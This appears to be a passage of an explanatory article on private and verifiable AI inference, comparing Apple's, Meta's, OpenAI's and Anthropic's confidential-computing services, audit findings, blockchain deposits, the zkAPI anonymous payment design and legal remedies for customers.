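Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and those servers keep nothing after they reply. Apple publishes the software images and the source code of some security-critical parts for outsiders to inspect. Researchers can run the software on their own Macs, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. But Apple designs the chips and writes the software, so users have to trust one company for more of the system than they would with Meta's.

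Meta built a similar service for summarising unread WhatsApp messages, described in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). The phone first gets an anonymous credential, which shows that it is a genuine WhatsApp client without revealing whose phone it is. It then connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so Meta doesn't see the phone's internet address. A system without access to the user's identity picks a TEE, and the phone checks the TEE's attestation before sending any messages. An attacker who controlled one machine in a thousand could not direct a chosen person to that machine, and would receive any given request only about 0.1% of the time.

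The phone and the protected machines that serve it also check the software against a log that Cloudflare maintains. Meta logs the fingerprints of its models and system prompts, so the system gives some assurance about which model ran as well as about privacy. However, Meta describes the log as a simple list kept by a third party, not a Merkle tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to sign an entry for Meta and leave it off the public list.

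Eligible researchers can get the programs, the list of withdrawn software and the identities of the processors that Meta authorises. The processor list is a sensible response to TEE.fail, because a forged attestation from a home server would not match any processor on it. Outsiders can see when the models and system prompts change but cannot examine them.

Meta commissioned two audits before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The other audit, by NCC Group (2025), found 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

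Some of the serious flaws would have let an attacker pass the phone's checks. The attestation originally contained no fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker who stole a machine's keys and attestation once could have impersonated it indefinitely. Another flaw let the host computer give the protected machine false descriptions of its hardware, which could give access to the machine's memory without changing the measurement.

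Trail of Bits reports that Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly before the launch, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. Researchers still have trouble reproducing the software images to confirm that they match the source code. Even so, Meta's service has had more professional scrutiny than its smaller rivals. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice.

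OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It presented its Private Inference service in September 2026, and on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a small group of customers was testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing in isolated hardware that produces attestations. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), describes the service as an alpha version with no published price. Outsiders can read OpenAI's white paper, but most customers cannot yet check a running machine.

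Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in 2025, in which protected virtual machines handle the decrypted prompts. Outsiders can criticise the design, but customers can't use it to check what Anthropic is running today. In September 2026 Anthropic also announced EFS, which keeps business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. This gives customers control of stored copies, but the model still needs access to each prompt to answer it.

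Both companies are also trying to detect misuse without having staff read the prompts. OpenAI offers automated safety reviews that hide the content from its employees. Under EFS, Anthropic's automated monitoring sends alerts directly to the customer. A decentralised network that hides prompts from its operators could use similar software, but someone would still have to decide what counts as misuse and whom to cut off.

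### What a blockchain adds

A smart contract can hold the customer's payment and the provider's deposit, and pay them out without a court or a bank. Its rules can only depend on facts that a program can check, such as a missed deadline, an invalid proof or two signatures from the same provider on conflicting fingerprints. It can't detect whether an employee read a prompt. A centralised company could also put up such a deposit and still keep all its models in its own data centres.

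Smart contracts also need the answer and the evidence on the chain, but a company can put them there itself. It could sign the answer, and Ethereum would check the signature for about 3,000 gas. If the contract's users did not want to rely on the company's claim, it could submit a compressed proof instead. The contract runs on a blockchain, but the model can still run at a single company.

Open entry is harder for a company to copy. Anyone with the right hardware and a deposit can join a permissionless network as an operator, while a company chooses its own suppliers and a log's customers choose their witnesses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a network with an invitation list isn't really decentralised, because whoever controls the list controls the network. But its Ritual author adds that a network open to everyone can still have all its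 machines in one company's US data centres.

Extra operators strengthen integrity but weaken privacy, so the lender might reasonably want many independent checkers for a public calculation and only one well-guarded machine for its loan applications.

### Paying for a closed model anonymously

A blockchain can also be useful for paying a centralised provider. On 1 October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation and the Open Anonymity Project launched zkAPI, which lets people pay for AI models without revealing who they are. *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026) describes how it works.

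1. The user deposits ether, USDC or another token in a contract on Ethereum, which records the balance as a private note.
2. The user's software creates a zero-knowledge proof that one of the funded notes backs the request, without revealing which one.
3. A zkAPI server checks the proof and issues a temporary API key with a spending limit.
4. The user sends prompts directly to the AI provider with that key.
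5. When the key expires, the server deducts what the user spent from the private balance.

The provider sees the prompts but not who paid for them, and the payment server never handles the prompts. With an ordinary account, the provider sees both the prompts and who paid for them, so it can combine years of a customer's questions into one profile.

The system is based on a design that Crapis and Buterin described in February in *ZK API Usage Credits*. The design also has to stop anonymous users from spending the same money twice. Each user has a secret number k, and each payment ticket has its own secret slope a. To use a ticket, the user sends a point on the line y = k + ax, where x is a hash of the request.

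Suppose k = 7 and a = 3. A request with x = 2 gives y = 13. This reveals nothing about k, because every possible k fits some slope. If the user spends the same ticket on a second request with x = 5, the server also gets y = 22 and can work out the slope, a = (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and the secret, k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who knows the secret can claim the user's deposit, so a user who cheats can lose the deposit even if nobody knows their name.

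The cost of an answer depends on its length, so each ticket reserves a maximum amount and the server refunds the unused part. A user with a $10 deposit and a 50-cent maximum can make 20 requests. If each costs 10 cents, the refunds come to $8, which is enough to reserve another 16. The user's software proves that the balance is sufficient without showing the server the refunds the user has collected.

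Replies to the proposal raised several ways users could still lose their anonymity. A participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion pointed out that the deposit is a public transaction, so anyone watching the chain could trace it to a person through an exchange's identity checks. A former engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, warned that a server could group requests by length and response time. One popular program for serving models had a flaw, since fixed, that made it possible to tell very reliably from timing alone whether two requests began with the same text.

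Prompts can also identify their authors. The lender would gain little from zkAPI, since its loan applications contain the applicants' names and probably its own. It would also need private inference, which the replies suggest combining with anonymous payment. Together, the two could stop a provider from learning what the customer asked or who the customer was.

One critic in the discussion doubted that this needs a blockchain at all, because OpenAI already sells prepaid credits without one. Ordinary credits are tied to an account, but a company could sell prepaid tokens in a form similar to WhatsApp's anonymous credentials, which work without a blockchain. The company would know who bought tokens but not which requests each buyer made. With a blockchain, a contract holds the unspent balance instead of the company, and the customer doesn't need a bank account or a card.

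With zkAPI, the provider still runs the model, so it can withdraw the model or refuse the keys.

### Legal and automatic remedies

If the lender discovers that its host has been running a cheaper model for three months, it may not have a clear claim for breach of contract. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an online survey of checking methods, API contracts typically do not require the weights that ran to be those of the model on the bill. A lender with enough bargaining power could ask for a clause that names the fingerprint. A proof or attestation would then help it show in court whether the host kept its promise.

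The amounts involved might still be too small for a lawsuit. If the lender pays $200 a month and the cheaper model was worth half that, it has overpaid by $300 over three months. Software contracts also commonly limit damages to about a year's fees, here $2,400, which would cover little of a $40,000 loss caused by a bad answer. An automatic refund would be more useful for the $300, if the lender had evidence that a smart contract could check.

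An operator's deposit would not necessarily cover the $40,000 either. In the earlier example, a 99-cent deposit was enough to deter an operator from swapping models to save a cent, but it would not cover a large loss. To insure customers against such losses, the operator would have to lock up far more money, and customers would pay for it through higher prices.

For privacy, the law has clearer advantages. The fake secrets that HD Moore planted in prompts for the Dragos study were good evidence of leaks, but a person had to interpret them. A court can order a company to hand over its records and make its staff answer questions, and a regulator can act for thousands of customers who have each lost little. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US charges that it had kept children's voice recordings and undermined parents' requests to delete them. European law allows fines of up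 to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue for serious data protection breaches.

A large company also has a reputation to protect. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential machines before joining Apple, argues that ordering staff to steal customers' data makes no business sense because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". This is a reasonable argument about Google, but it hardly applies to the anonymous resellers in the shadow-API audit. If a customer can't identify the seller, a deposit may be the only remedy.

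Legal remedies also fail when the government wants the data. The Ritual author notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which come with gag orders, in 2023. Customers cannot sue over a disclosure they never learn about. A smart contract wouldn't detect the disclosure either, so customers are better protected if the provider has no readable data to hand over.

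Automatic penalties can also be unjust. Crapis and Buterin propose a second deposit that the server can destroy if a user breaks its rules, for example by asking for help building a weapon. The server cannot keep the money, so it doesn't profit from false accusations, and the blockchain records each penalty so that outsiders can see how often the server imposes them. But the proposal describes no way for a user to appeal if a filter wrongly flags a harmless question.

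Anonymous customers also find it harder to use the courts. The former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that a dishonest server could overstate the cost and keep part of the refund, and the customer could not dispute it without giving up anonymity. The engineer suggested fixed prices for a few standard lengths of request and answer, so that the server would have no individual costs to misreport. Customers would pay perhaps 20 to 40% more, for capacity they did not use.
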